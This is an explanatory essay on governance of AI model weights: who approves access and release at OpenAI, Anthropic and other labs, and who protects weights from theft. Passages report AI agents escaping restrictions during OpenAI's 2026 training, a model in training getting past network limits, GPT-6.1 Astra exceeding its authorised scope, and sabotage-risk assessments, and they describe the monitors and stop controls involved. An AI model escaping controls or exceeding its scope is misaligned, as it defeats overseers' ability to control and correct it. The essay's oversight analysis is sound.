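# Who Decides on Access to AI Model Weights, and Who Is Responsible for Protecting Them

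## What are model weights, and which decisions about them need an owner?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. A company that trains a large model therefore has to decide which of its staff may handle the weights, which outside firms may store them, whether customers may use the model, and whether to publish the weights. Someone also has to be responsible if a copy is stolen or if the company publishes weights it should have kept private. Companies divide these jobs among executives, security chiefs, committees and boards, and the law has begun to require them to assign certain jobs.

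### What a copy contains

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, made up of vast numbers of simple processing units with connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of one such connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Training covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting weights are stored in a set of files, which for the largest models runs to terabytes.

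Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. A checkpoint from the end of the first training stage (pre-training) has broad knowledge, but developers have not yet trained it to refuse harmful requests. A company deciding who may copy "the model" is therefore deciding about a collection of files, some with fewer safeguards than the version the public uses.

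The model is also only one part of the product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. Filters that block dangerous questions and answers are usually part of the software around the models, so a copy of the weights does not include them.

### Why a thief would want one, and why nobody can take it back

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wants to reproduce such a model needs that computing power, the training data and the techniques its engineers have accumulated. A rival who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and chips to run it on. The architecture, meaning the structure of the model before training, may be possible to infer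 from the weights, and RAND estimated at the time that running the model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). These prices are old, but they show how much less it costs to run a stolen model than to train one. *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on protecting models while they run, describes weights as the whole accumulated investment in compact, executable form, which a competitor could use at negligible extra cost.

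Thieves can have motives other than money. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report on gaps in the defences of OpenAI and Anthropic, points out that a thief could run the model without the safeguards its developer applies to the commercial version. The stolen copy would lack the developer's external filters. It would still have the refusals trained into the weights, but Bengio and colleagues note that further training can remove them. A thief has no reputation or licence to lose by doing so.

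It is hard to say how often this happens. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both findings can be true if a leak by someone who already had the file is counted separately from a break-in. A year later, the Israeli news site ynet's account of the Financial Times report, *חשש בארה"ב* ("Concern in the US"), still mentioned no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. This is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because copying leaves the original in place. A company can therefore have its weights stolen without noticing, and a company that does notice may prefer not to disclose it.

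A developer cannot recall model weights once someone else has a copy. The owner of a stolen password can change it so that the old one stops working, but weights have no equivalent because the file runs on any suitable computer without contacting the developer. A holder who deletes one copy under a court order may have another. The same is true of weights that the developer published on purpose.

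A company can make its model weights easier to protect by keeping them on a few secured servers. A later RAND report contrasts weights with algorithmic insights, which are found in code, documents and people's heads and can leak through a conversation or a glimpsed screen. Weights can also take up a terabyte, which makes them harder to steal than an idea.

### Forms of access, and what the company can revoke

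The table runs from the recipient who can do least to the one who can do most.

| Form of access | What the recipient can do | What the developer can still revoke |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for customers | Send requests through an app or programming interface; sometimes adapt a version that stays on the developer's machines | Any account, any feature, or the whole service |
| Internal use through an interface | The same for staff, sometimes with models that no customer has seen | Accounts and running jobs |
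| Raw access for staff | Read the weights themselves, and so copy or alter them | The permission, and any copy still on monitored systems |
| Copy at a cloud host or evaluator | Run the model on the holder's own machines, within the contract | The contract and the keys; deletion depends largely on the holder |
| Open-weight release | Download, run, alter and pass on | The official download page |

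With hosted access, the developer can update the filters, watch for misuse, cut off a user or shut the model down (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). An incident in April 2026 shows that these controls are useful even after a security failure. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a contractor's employee found a way into a restricted Anthropic model and let colleagues in. The group reportedly stuck to harmless tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them and cut off their access. Anthropic could not have cut them off if they had had their own copy of the weights.

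Even here, though, customers keep the answers they have already received, and they can use them to train a smaller model to imitate the larger one. Engineers call this distillation, and Bengio and colleagues warn that it can spread advanced capabilities even when the original weights stay where they are.

Inside the company, the important distinction is between using a model and reading its weights. RAND found that most uses do not need full read access. A developer can provide a copy-resistant interface that lets researchers run the model but not extract it. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access at all. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought so deep a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested that better interfaces would ease much of this disagreement, which seems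 right because a limit of thirty people is far less disruptive if the other thousand can still do their experiments.

Copies outside the company exist for practical reasons. *CloakLM* explains that a developer serving millions of requests has to spread the work over rented chips, shared data centres and several regions. Each location holds the same unchanging file. RAND warns that however good the main defences are, a thief can take a less secure extra copy instead. Its 2024 press release therefore listed urgent measures starting with centralising all copies on a limited number of monitored systems.

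Hardware may eventually give the developer more leverage over a host. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted or sealed off while a chip works on it, so a developer who controlled the keys could in principle make a host's copy of the weights useless. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it in 2024 but did not consider it ready for production. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still ranked it fourth among the field's most important tasks.

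Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, do not always need a copy of the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access, each allowing evaluators to inspect more of the model than the last. It says black-box access, essentially questions and answers, may suit a minor update or a low-risk model, while grey-box access may suit a release with a large jump in capability. Someone at the company has to choose the level of access and whether the evaluator works on the developer's machines or its own.

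Open-weight release is the last step in the sequence. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but determined ones will find another copy. RAND concluded that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. A decision to publish therefore also ends the job of protecting those weights, and the person responsible for that job might reasonably expect to be told beforehand.

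### Four roles in one request

Suppose a researcher asks to copy a checkpoint from the company's main storage to a second computing cluster for an experiment. Somebody has to decide whether the experiment is worth the risk of one more copy. That person may approve the request, refuse it, or allow the copy for only two weeks.

A different named person, the security owner, is responsible for protecting the weights from theft and unauthorised use. The security owner sets the conditions for any copy, such as encryption and a short list of users, and has to explain what went wrong if the checkpoint is leaked online.

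An engineer operates the technical control, a mechanism such as encryption, logging or an access gate that enforces or records a decision. The engineer issues the key, logs the transfer and deletes the copy after two weeks. Somebody else oversees the other three. This person reads the log, asks why if the copy still exists in week five, and reports to people who can change the arrangement.

One person can hold several of these roles, and in a small company probably will, but confusing the roles causes problems. The engineer may be able to make the copy at any time, but that ability doesn't include the authority to approve it. A security owner who cannot refuse a request takes the blame for other people's decisions. RAND's requirements for defence against capable states include a security team with the power to put security ahead of other stakeholders' wishes. If the head of the researcher's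 own project makes the decision, the person weighing the risk also wants the results. Oversight is limited too, because an overseer who finds a theft in the log days later cannot undo it.

The same division applies to much bigger requests. If the researcher's employer wants to release the model, the person or body that makes the final decision is the release approver.

### Technical and institutional control

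*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) helps clarify these roles by distinguishing technical control from institutional control. Technical control concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that this should be done.

The distinction between technical and institutional control comes from writing about AI systems in general, but it also applies to the checkpoint. An access gate that blocks every copy without an approval is technical control. Institutional control requires an approver with four things: information about what this checkpoint can do and where it is going; authority to make a refusal stick when a senior researcher complains; independence, meaning that the approver's pay and promotion should not depend on the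 experiment; and enough time to read the request before the transfer. If any of these is missing, the gate still blocks unapproved copies, but everyone gets approval. The reverse failure is as common a worry. An approver with all four is powerless if two hundred engineers can read the file without asking.

It is easy to underrate how much decision-makers need time and information as well as authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the AI agents that escaped their restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and evaluations in 2026. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. The authority to stop the agents was of little use during those two months because the people involved did not know they needed it.

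Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent it before the point of no return. Most entries in the table above are such points. A developer can correct a bad decision on hosted access a week later, but a bad decision on raw access may become final the moment someone moves the file. Their argument is conceptual, and they concede that no theory they cite proves their remedies would work. That proof isn't needed to test whether a role has any substance by checking whether its holder can stop an irreversible decision in time.

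### Accepting the risk that remains

Safeguards seldom eliminate a risk, and what remains after the company applies them is called residual risk. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to go ahead despite that risk. For example, an insider could still steal the researcher's copy even with encryption and a two-week limit. An approver accepts this risk by writing it down and signing. Replying "fine" to a chat message doesn't count as risk acceptance.

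For larger decisions, many developers have a safety framework, which is a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. Zhang describes these frameworks as nested if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has passed a defined level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the company must apply safeguards that it named in advance. Nearly all published frameworks set thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and with cyberattacks. A developer might restrict a model to verified users if it crosses a lower threshold, and rule out public release if it crosses a high one. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, though Zhang cautions that nobody knows whether companies would keep their commitments under pressure.

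Even with if-then rules, someone has to judge whether ambiguous test results mean that a model has crossed a threshold. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, a model that passes every test still carries an unknown amount of risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it.

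Companies often simplify this by looking at marginal risk, the risk a new model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. That is sensible for a single release, but Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases can add up to a large total even when each looks acceptable. An approver who signs off only on the latest increase doesn't decide whether the total is acceptable, so nobody makes that decision unless the company assigns it to someone.

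## Who has the final say on releasing a model?

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, or picks someone else to decide. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can stop the release, but the chief executive doesn't need its prior consent. Anthropic spreads the decision over more people. Published safety frameworks from some other developers don't identify who makes it.

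### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses AI risks that could cause thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two capability thresholds for each area. A model at the "High" threshold would make an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A model at the "Critical" threshold would create a danger with no precedent.

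Before OpenAI releases a model, staff run automated tests on it and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for stronger evidence, such as a laboratory study or an attempt by specialists to misuse the model. The SAG takes test scores into account, but they don't determine its conclusion on their own. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

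A model that crosses a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report. Staff use it to list the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release.

Under Appendix B of the framework, the SAG's recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates. That person is the release approver, who makes the go or no-go decision and accepts any residual risk. OpenAI sets no limit on whom the CEO may designate, so in principle the CEO could choose the executive whose product depends on the model's release.

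The SAG has little protection against the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs and might therefore be able to overrule a worried majority. Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, and OpenAI states that the SAG has no ability to "filibuster". Each of these rules is defensible for an advisory body, but together they make the SAG's influence depend on how much the CEO wants its advice.

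The SAG does appear to have the final say on whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. That decision matters because a model outside the framework skips the whole process. Even this power does not fit easily with Appendix B, which makes leadership responsible for "all final decisions".

*OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a summary of the framework's first version, already describes the same one-year appointments by the CEO.

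### What the board can stop

Appendix B, as of April 2025, applies ordinary corporate oversight to safety. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports from leadership. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary".

The SSC gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept the new structure, and it agreed to terms with them that let the SSC require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, which gives him some independence from the business.

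The SSC can stop a release, but Appendix B includes no step requiring its approval before launch. If the committee doesn't hear about a planned release, or hears too late to stop it, the CEO's decision stands.

Directors might also be unwilling to use such a power against a determined CEO. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its CEO, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, he returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Stopping one release is a much smaller step than dismissing a CEO, and staff might well support it. Still, SSC members know what happened to those directors and may be reluctant to confront Altman.

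Attorneys general put some outside pressure on AI labs. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The case concerns development and testing, so it may not clarify who can approve a release.

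### Research, internal use and public release

By the time a company considers a public release, its own staff may have used the model for months. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally, as well as any major change to an existing model, such as publishing its weights. It also covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that only staff will use, if they substantially advance what such systems can do. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

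OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. It sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI therefore has to work out which framework applies before deciding whether a model satisfies it. The 2026 document refers readers back to Appendix B for who approves deployment.

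Three months later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the older framework to cover safeguards across training as well as deployment. The announcement named no new release approver, though the press called the change a rewrite. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The company was still working on a framework to codify this.

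OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The SAG may review these determinations, and the SSC oversees them. Both bodies therefore still have a role after the changes, and Appendix B remains the best available guide to who decides. Because the document says only that the SAG "may" review the determinations, staff might begin using a model internally without a SAG review.

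OpenAI now keeps frontier models off the live internet during research. Once a model is deployed internally, staff can give it wider access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* ("OpenAI reveals a loss-of-control scare"), a Chinese news summary of the November post. A model that misbehaves at this stage can do damage even if no customer has used it.

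OpenAI has made staff well below the CEO responsible for stopping such a model. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. According to IT之家, a technical control called the Control Room can then cut off a research job's further output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction.

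It makes sense to let many people stop a model and few people start one, because an unnecessary pause usually only causes delay. Restarting is harder. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got past its network restrictions on 20 September. Pressure to resume grows with each day of such a halt, and being able to stop a model quickly does not determine who resists that pressure.

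### Anthropic's executives and its Trust

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has given one company executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), more formal power than the SAG has. Under the versions in force from October 2024 until February 2026, the CEO and the RSO jointly decided whether a model had stayed below a capability threshold and settled any questions about deploying it. Before the company went ahead, they had to give their decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

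Read literally, this let the RSO block a release by refusing to agree. The board and the Trust also learned of the decision in advance, while Appendix B doesn't guarantee the SSC advance notice. But the RSO was an insider. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He had more standing to resist the CEO than a junior safety manager would, but as a co-founder he also had a large stake in the company's success.

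Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the joint decision shows how the company divided authority before then and may not describe its current rule. The company has since made several smaller changes (Anthropic, 2026). In April it clarified that it can pause development even when the policy doesn't require it to. Later that month it let the Trust request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all its deployed models. The Trust can also approve or reject the reviewers the company chooses, and Anthropic must brief it regularly.

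The Trust is a group of people who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors. Its new powers give it better information but not a vote on each release. Its power over the board is greater but takes longer to have an effect. If the trustees thought the CEO was reckless, they could elect directors willing to restrain or replace him, but that would do little to stop a launch planned for the following week.

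Who decides matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it now often is. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It responded by publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models well beyond Opus 4.5.

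### How four other developers divided the decision

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists internal and external oversight among the features these policies share. METR cautions that each policy is distinct, and they differ greatly on who makes the final decision. The table covers the frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so their current rules may differ.

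| Developer | Who assesses or recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | What the framework leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Staff prepare a safety case, an argument that the risk is acceptable | An "appropriate corporate governance body", such as one of several internal safety councils | No one specified | Which council decides in a given case, and whether the CEO can overrule it |
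| Meta | Internal experts, with outside experts where appropriate | A leadership team | No one specified | Who belongs to the team and how it settles a disagreement |
| Microsoft | Staff submit test results and a recommendation | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | The board has general oversight | Whether the board can stop a particular release |
| xAI | "Risk owners" responsible for particular dangers | No one specified | No one specified | Who gives the final approval |

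Google DeepMind's rule comes closest to requiring consent. A governance body must find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that has reached one of the company's critical capability levels. However, the body's members come from within Google, and it is unclear whether a chief executive who disagreed with them could ask someone else to decide. Microsoft's arrangement resembles OpenAI's, in that executives receive advice and then make the decision. xAI's approach is the weakest on this point, because an employee responsible for reducing the risk of cyberattacks may have no say over whether the company launches a model that increases it.

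### When the advisers say no and the CEO says yes

Suppose OpenAI has a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon, which puts it at the High threshold. The company plans to offer it to all ChatGPT users on Thursday. On Monday the SAG learns that testers got past the filters too often. It recommends six more weeks of work, or a release limited to verified laboratories. A competitor has just launched a similar model, and the CEO doesn't want to wait.

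OpenAI's framework rules out deploying a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. To launch a model whose safeguards the SAG considers inadequate, the CEO would therefore have to conclude that they are sufficient. He would be overruling the SAG on a technical judgement, while the company still formally complied with its framework.

The competitor's launch might let OpenAI relax its own requirements, which it may do if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. A careful CEO would not rely on this exception, because nobody is likely to have confirmed much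 about the rival's filters by Wednesday.

If OpenAI approves a launch, the *Frontier Governance Framework* requires it to document why it considers the risk acceptable and what would undermine that reasoning, drawing on the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Employees can request a summary of those recommendations, subject to limits for very sensitive information. OpenAI will publish its reasons for deploying the model, but it does not promise to publish an SAG recommendation against deployment.

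The outcome now depends on when the SSC finds out. If Kolter hears on Wednesday night, his committee can halt the launch. If he hears on Friday, it can still order OpenAI to withdraw the model, because customers have only hosted access. Some may already have received answers they shouldn't have. With an open-weight release, an order on Friday would be too late, because people could already have downloaded the weights.

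Appendix B doesn't require anyone to tell the SSC when the CEO rejects the SAG's advice. The SAG's chair, whom the CEO appointed, is the obvious person to do so. Any employee could also use the company's procedure for raising concerns, but that is a lot to expect of someone who has only one evening to act.

Under Anthropic's earlier rules, a Responsible Scaling Officer who agreed with the advisers could have refused to approve the launch. If the officer had sided with the CEO, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would still have received the documents before the launch went ahead.

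### GPT-6.1 Astra and the Bing test in India

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, which cited the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back but did not say which person or body made the decision.

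Under Appendix B, the decision belonged to Altman or his delegate. The SAG may have recommended it, and the SSC had the power to insist on it. Everyone may also have agreed as soon as they saw the results. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened. The episode shows that OpenAI can refuse to release a model it had planned to sell, but it gives little evidence of what would happen if the SAG objected and the CEO did not.

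In an older case, Microsoft apparently bypassed the Deployment Safety Board, which it had set up with OpenAI to review models before major releases. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. The New York Times reported his claim in June 2024.

Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the joint board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. OpenAI publicly defended its safety record in general terms.

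The tests were small and the case predates both companies' current frameworks, but it is still instructive because nobody challenged the joint board's formal authority. Microsoft could run the model, so the board depended on Microsoft to ask for a review. Someone at Microsoft may have thought that a limited test didn't count as a release. A company can reduce this risk by stating exactly which tests need approval and having an engineer withhold the model until approval is given.

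### One decider or an independent veto?

One argument for having a single person decide is that if the CEO approves a release and it goes badly, everyone knows whose decision it was. A committee can spread the blame so widely that no member feels much of it. The CEO can also weigh things that a safety group has little reason to consider, such as the value of a cybersecurity model to the hospitals it would protect. A group that can only block releases, and that nobody blames for delays, may block too many.

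A company may also need to change its safeguards within hours because of new evidence, and OpenAI has a fast-track procedure for such cases. Requiring several bodies to agree on every change could delay a fix as easily as a reckless launch. This is a good argument against giving the SAG a veto over everything, but a much weaker one for letting the CEO launch a new model over the SAG's objection, because a launch is rarely an emergency.

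The main argument for a veto is that the CEO has strong incentives to underestimate the risk. The company receives the revenue from a release, while much of the possible harm would fall on people who have never dealt with the company. Competition makes this worse, because a cautious CEO may expect a less cautious rival to release something similar anyway. Advisers whom the CEO appoints can point out this bias but can't correct for it.

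Having members from outside the company isn't enough to make the SSC independent. Its members rely on employees to tell them what a model can do, and those employees work for the executives the committee oversees. This became a public issue in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the SSC and the SAG that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They denied leaking information to the press and said they had followed the company's norms. This is only their side of the dispute, but the concern applies whoever was right. If staff believe they could lose their jobs for speaking openly, they will tell the SSC less, which will make its power to halt a release less effective.

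Outside assessors could give the committee another source of information. In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Two months later the company announced a programme with staff from four organisations, and several researchers told reporters that it fell short of his promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Even with employee-like access, the assessors would have no vote on releases.

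A veto can also make the person who decides less careful. A CEO who knows that the SSC might intervene could approve a doubtful release and treat the committee's silence as agreement, while its members might assume that the CEO would never have approved anything dangerous. To avoid this, both would have to record their approval and their reasons before the launch.

The case for such a double approval is strongest where the company can't undo its mistake. If OpenAI wrongly delays a model by a month, it loses revenue and users go without the model for that month, but it can never recall weights it wrongly publishes. It would be reasonable to leave routine hosted releases to the CEO and require the SSC's consent for open-weight releases and for any model at the Critical threshold.

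For the remaining cases, OpenAI could make a smaller change. Whenever the CEO rejected the SAG's advice, the SAG's chair would have to send the recommendation to the SSC the same day, and the launch would wait for a fixed period, perhaps five working days. The CEO would still decide, but the SSC would have time to use the power it already has.

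## Who is responsible for protecting the weights?

The chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of a company's security, usually leads the work of protecting unreleased weights, which continues for as long as any copy exists. Research leaders, infrastructure engineers and cloud hosts also handle the weights, and a mistake by any of them could cause a leak. OpenAI publishes a list of protections for its weights but does not name the person responsible for them.

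### What it means to own an asset

Security managers in other industries have assigned this kind of responsibility for decades. ISO 27001, a widely used international standard for information security, requires an organisation to keep an inventory of its information and related assets and to name an owner for each. The owner doesn't need legal title. For example, the head of retail banking might be the asset owner for customer records that legally belong to the bank. Under the accompanying guidance, the owner makes sure that the company classifies the asset correctly, reviews who can use it and disposes of it properly. ISO 27001 also requires the owner of each risk to approve the plan for dealing with it and to accept whatever risk remains.

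Keeping the inventory may be the hardest part for an AI company, because training produces many checkpoints, and researchers and hosts make further copies. If the inventory lists a model but not the copy on a testing cluster, nobody is responsible for protecting that copy.

US government agencies rely more on a senior manager's signature. They follow the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Staff first categorise a computer system by the harm a breach could do, then choose and install security controls, which an assessor tests. The system owner, who is responsible for running it, sends the results and a plan for fixing any weaknesses to the senior manager, called the authorising official. That official decides whether the risk is acceptable and signs a document allowing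 or forbidding the system to operate. A deputy can do the preparation, but only the authorising official can sign.

Authorising officials typically control the system's budget or lead the operation that depends on it. They can pay for repairs, and they know what would be lost if they refused to authorise the system. They also have a reason to want the system running, so it matters that the assessor doesn't work for them.

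By the same reasoning, the CEO or head of research at an AI company would sign for the risk of theft, based on evidence from the CISO. A CISO who signs alone may accept a risk only because the budget can't cover the fix. An executive with a larger budget has to either fund the fix or sign for the risk. The executive may still sign too readily, but there would be a record of who accepted the risk.

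Many large companies also separate the people who run controls from those who oversee them and those who audit them. For model weights, an infrastructure engineer might encrypt the files and manage the keys, while a risk team would set the encryption rules and check the engineer's logs. Internal auditors, who report to the board and not to the CISO, would later examine whether anyone had done those checks. A company of a few hundred people may not have enough specialists to separate these roles. But if the same engineer encrypts the weights and checks the encryption, a copy they forgot to encrypt may go unnoticed.

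### The security chief and the people who handle the weights

In late 2023 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting one file, the weights of the company's Claude model. He said the file received more security resources than anything else. His small team also covered data and physical security at a company of about 300 people, and he was one of three senior leaders who reported directly to the CEO.

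Anthropic is much larger now, but Clinton's reporting line is still a useful example. A CISO who reports to the head of engineering has to ask that person to slow down their own projects, while one who reports to the CEO can at least take a disagreement to someone responsible for both security and research. Clinton also described part of his job as helping researchers succeed while keeping the weights secure, so he had to balance the two himself before any dispute reached the CEO.

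Much of the risk depends on decisions made outside the CISO's department. Research leaders decide how many checkpoints to keep and which experiments need another copy, and they know best what each checkpoint can do. Infrastructure teams build the storage and the tools that researchers use every day. If the security team sees these tools only after they are finished, researchers may already depend on an unsafe design.

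In plans from October 2024, Anthropic sought to involve its security team earlier and have it review every infrastructure change. It also planned to give researchers tools that worked without direct access to the weights, and to have an Executive Risk Council, sponsored by senior executives, oversee the security programmes. Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding, though it said many of the measures were already in place.

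The CISO is the natural security owner, but the head of research is a plausible asset owner in the ISO sense, because that person decides how the company uses the weights and could keep fewer of them. Either choice can work, as can giving both jobs to one executive. If the company splits them, it should decide in advance what happens when the head of research wants a new copy and the CISO objects. Otherwise, after a theft, each may be able to say the other was in charge.

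### Copies on a cloud host's machines

OpenAI said in October 2023 that it didn't distribute unreleased weights outside the company and its technology partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat. That policy, though restrictive, still allowed Microsoft to hold the weights.

Cloud companies usually divide security with their customers, an arrangement called shared responsibility. The host protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers apart. The customer, in this case the AI developer, decides who can log in and how to configure its storage. The developer is probably responsible if a thief gets in with its stolen password, and the host is responsible if a technician walks out of the data centre with a drive. Some failures involve both, as when a developer encrypts its weights but leaves the keys with the host and an insider there uses them.

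NIST published draft guidance on AI data centres in 2026 that treats security as the shared responsibility of data centre operators, tenants and model owners. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, although earlier NIST publications became conditions of government contracts. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that the draft's discussion of security measures puts more emphasis on operators, which makes some sense because they control the machines. But a developer could easily misread that emphasis as permission to worry less about copies of its weights on rented machines.

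NIST's general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, is clearer about outside services and leaves the customer's authorising official responsible for managing the risk. By the same principle, a developer that places a copy of its weights with a host remains responsible to the public for that copy, while the host is responsible to the developer under their contract. Damages won't bring back stolen weights, so before the transfer the developer's security owner has to inspect the host, limit the copies and settle who holds the keys.

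A developer that depends on its cloud host for money and chips may find it awkward to demand an inspection. Google and Amazon, for example, both invest in Anthropic and run large cloud businesses, and Google also builds competing models. The security owner needs the CEO's support to ask for an inspection, and the best time to ask is before the company signs the contract.

### RAND's five levels

The protection a company needs depends on who might attack. RAND (2024) set out five security levels, each matched to a more capable group of attackers than the last. To claim a level, a company must also meet all the requirements of the levels below it.

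| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of the measures | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic, widely available security products | None specified |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sound password rules, all copies on a few monitored systems | None specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces, an insider threat programme, tests by an elite outside team | Two |
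| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors | Four |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | Eight |

RAND's security levels do not cover insiders until SL3, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company that has only reached SL2. Such a company could therefore have good passwords, up-to-date software and well-monitored storage but little defence against an employee who wants to sell a copy of the weights.

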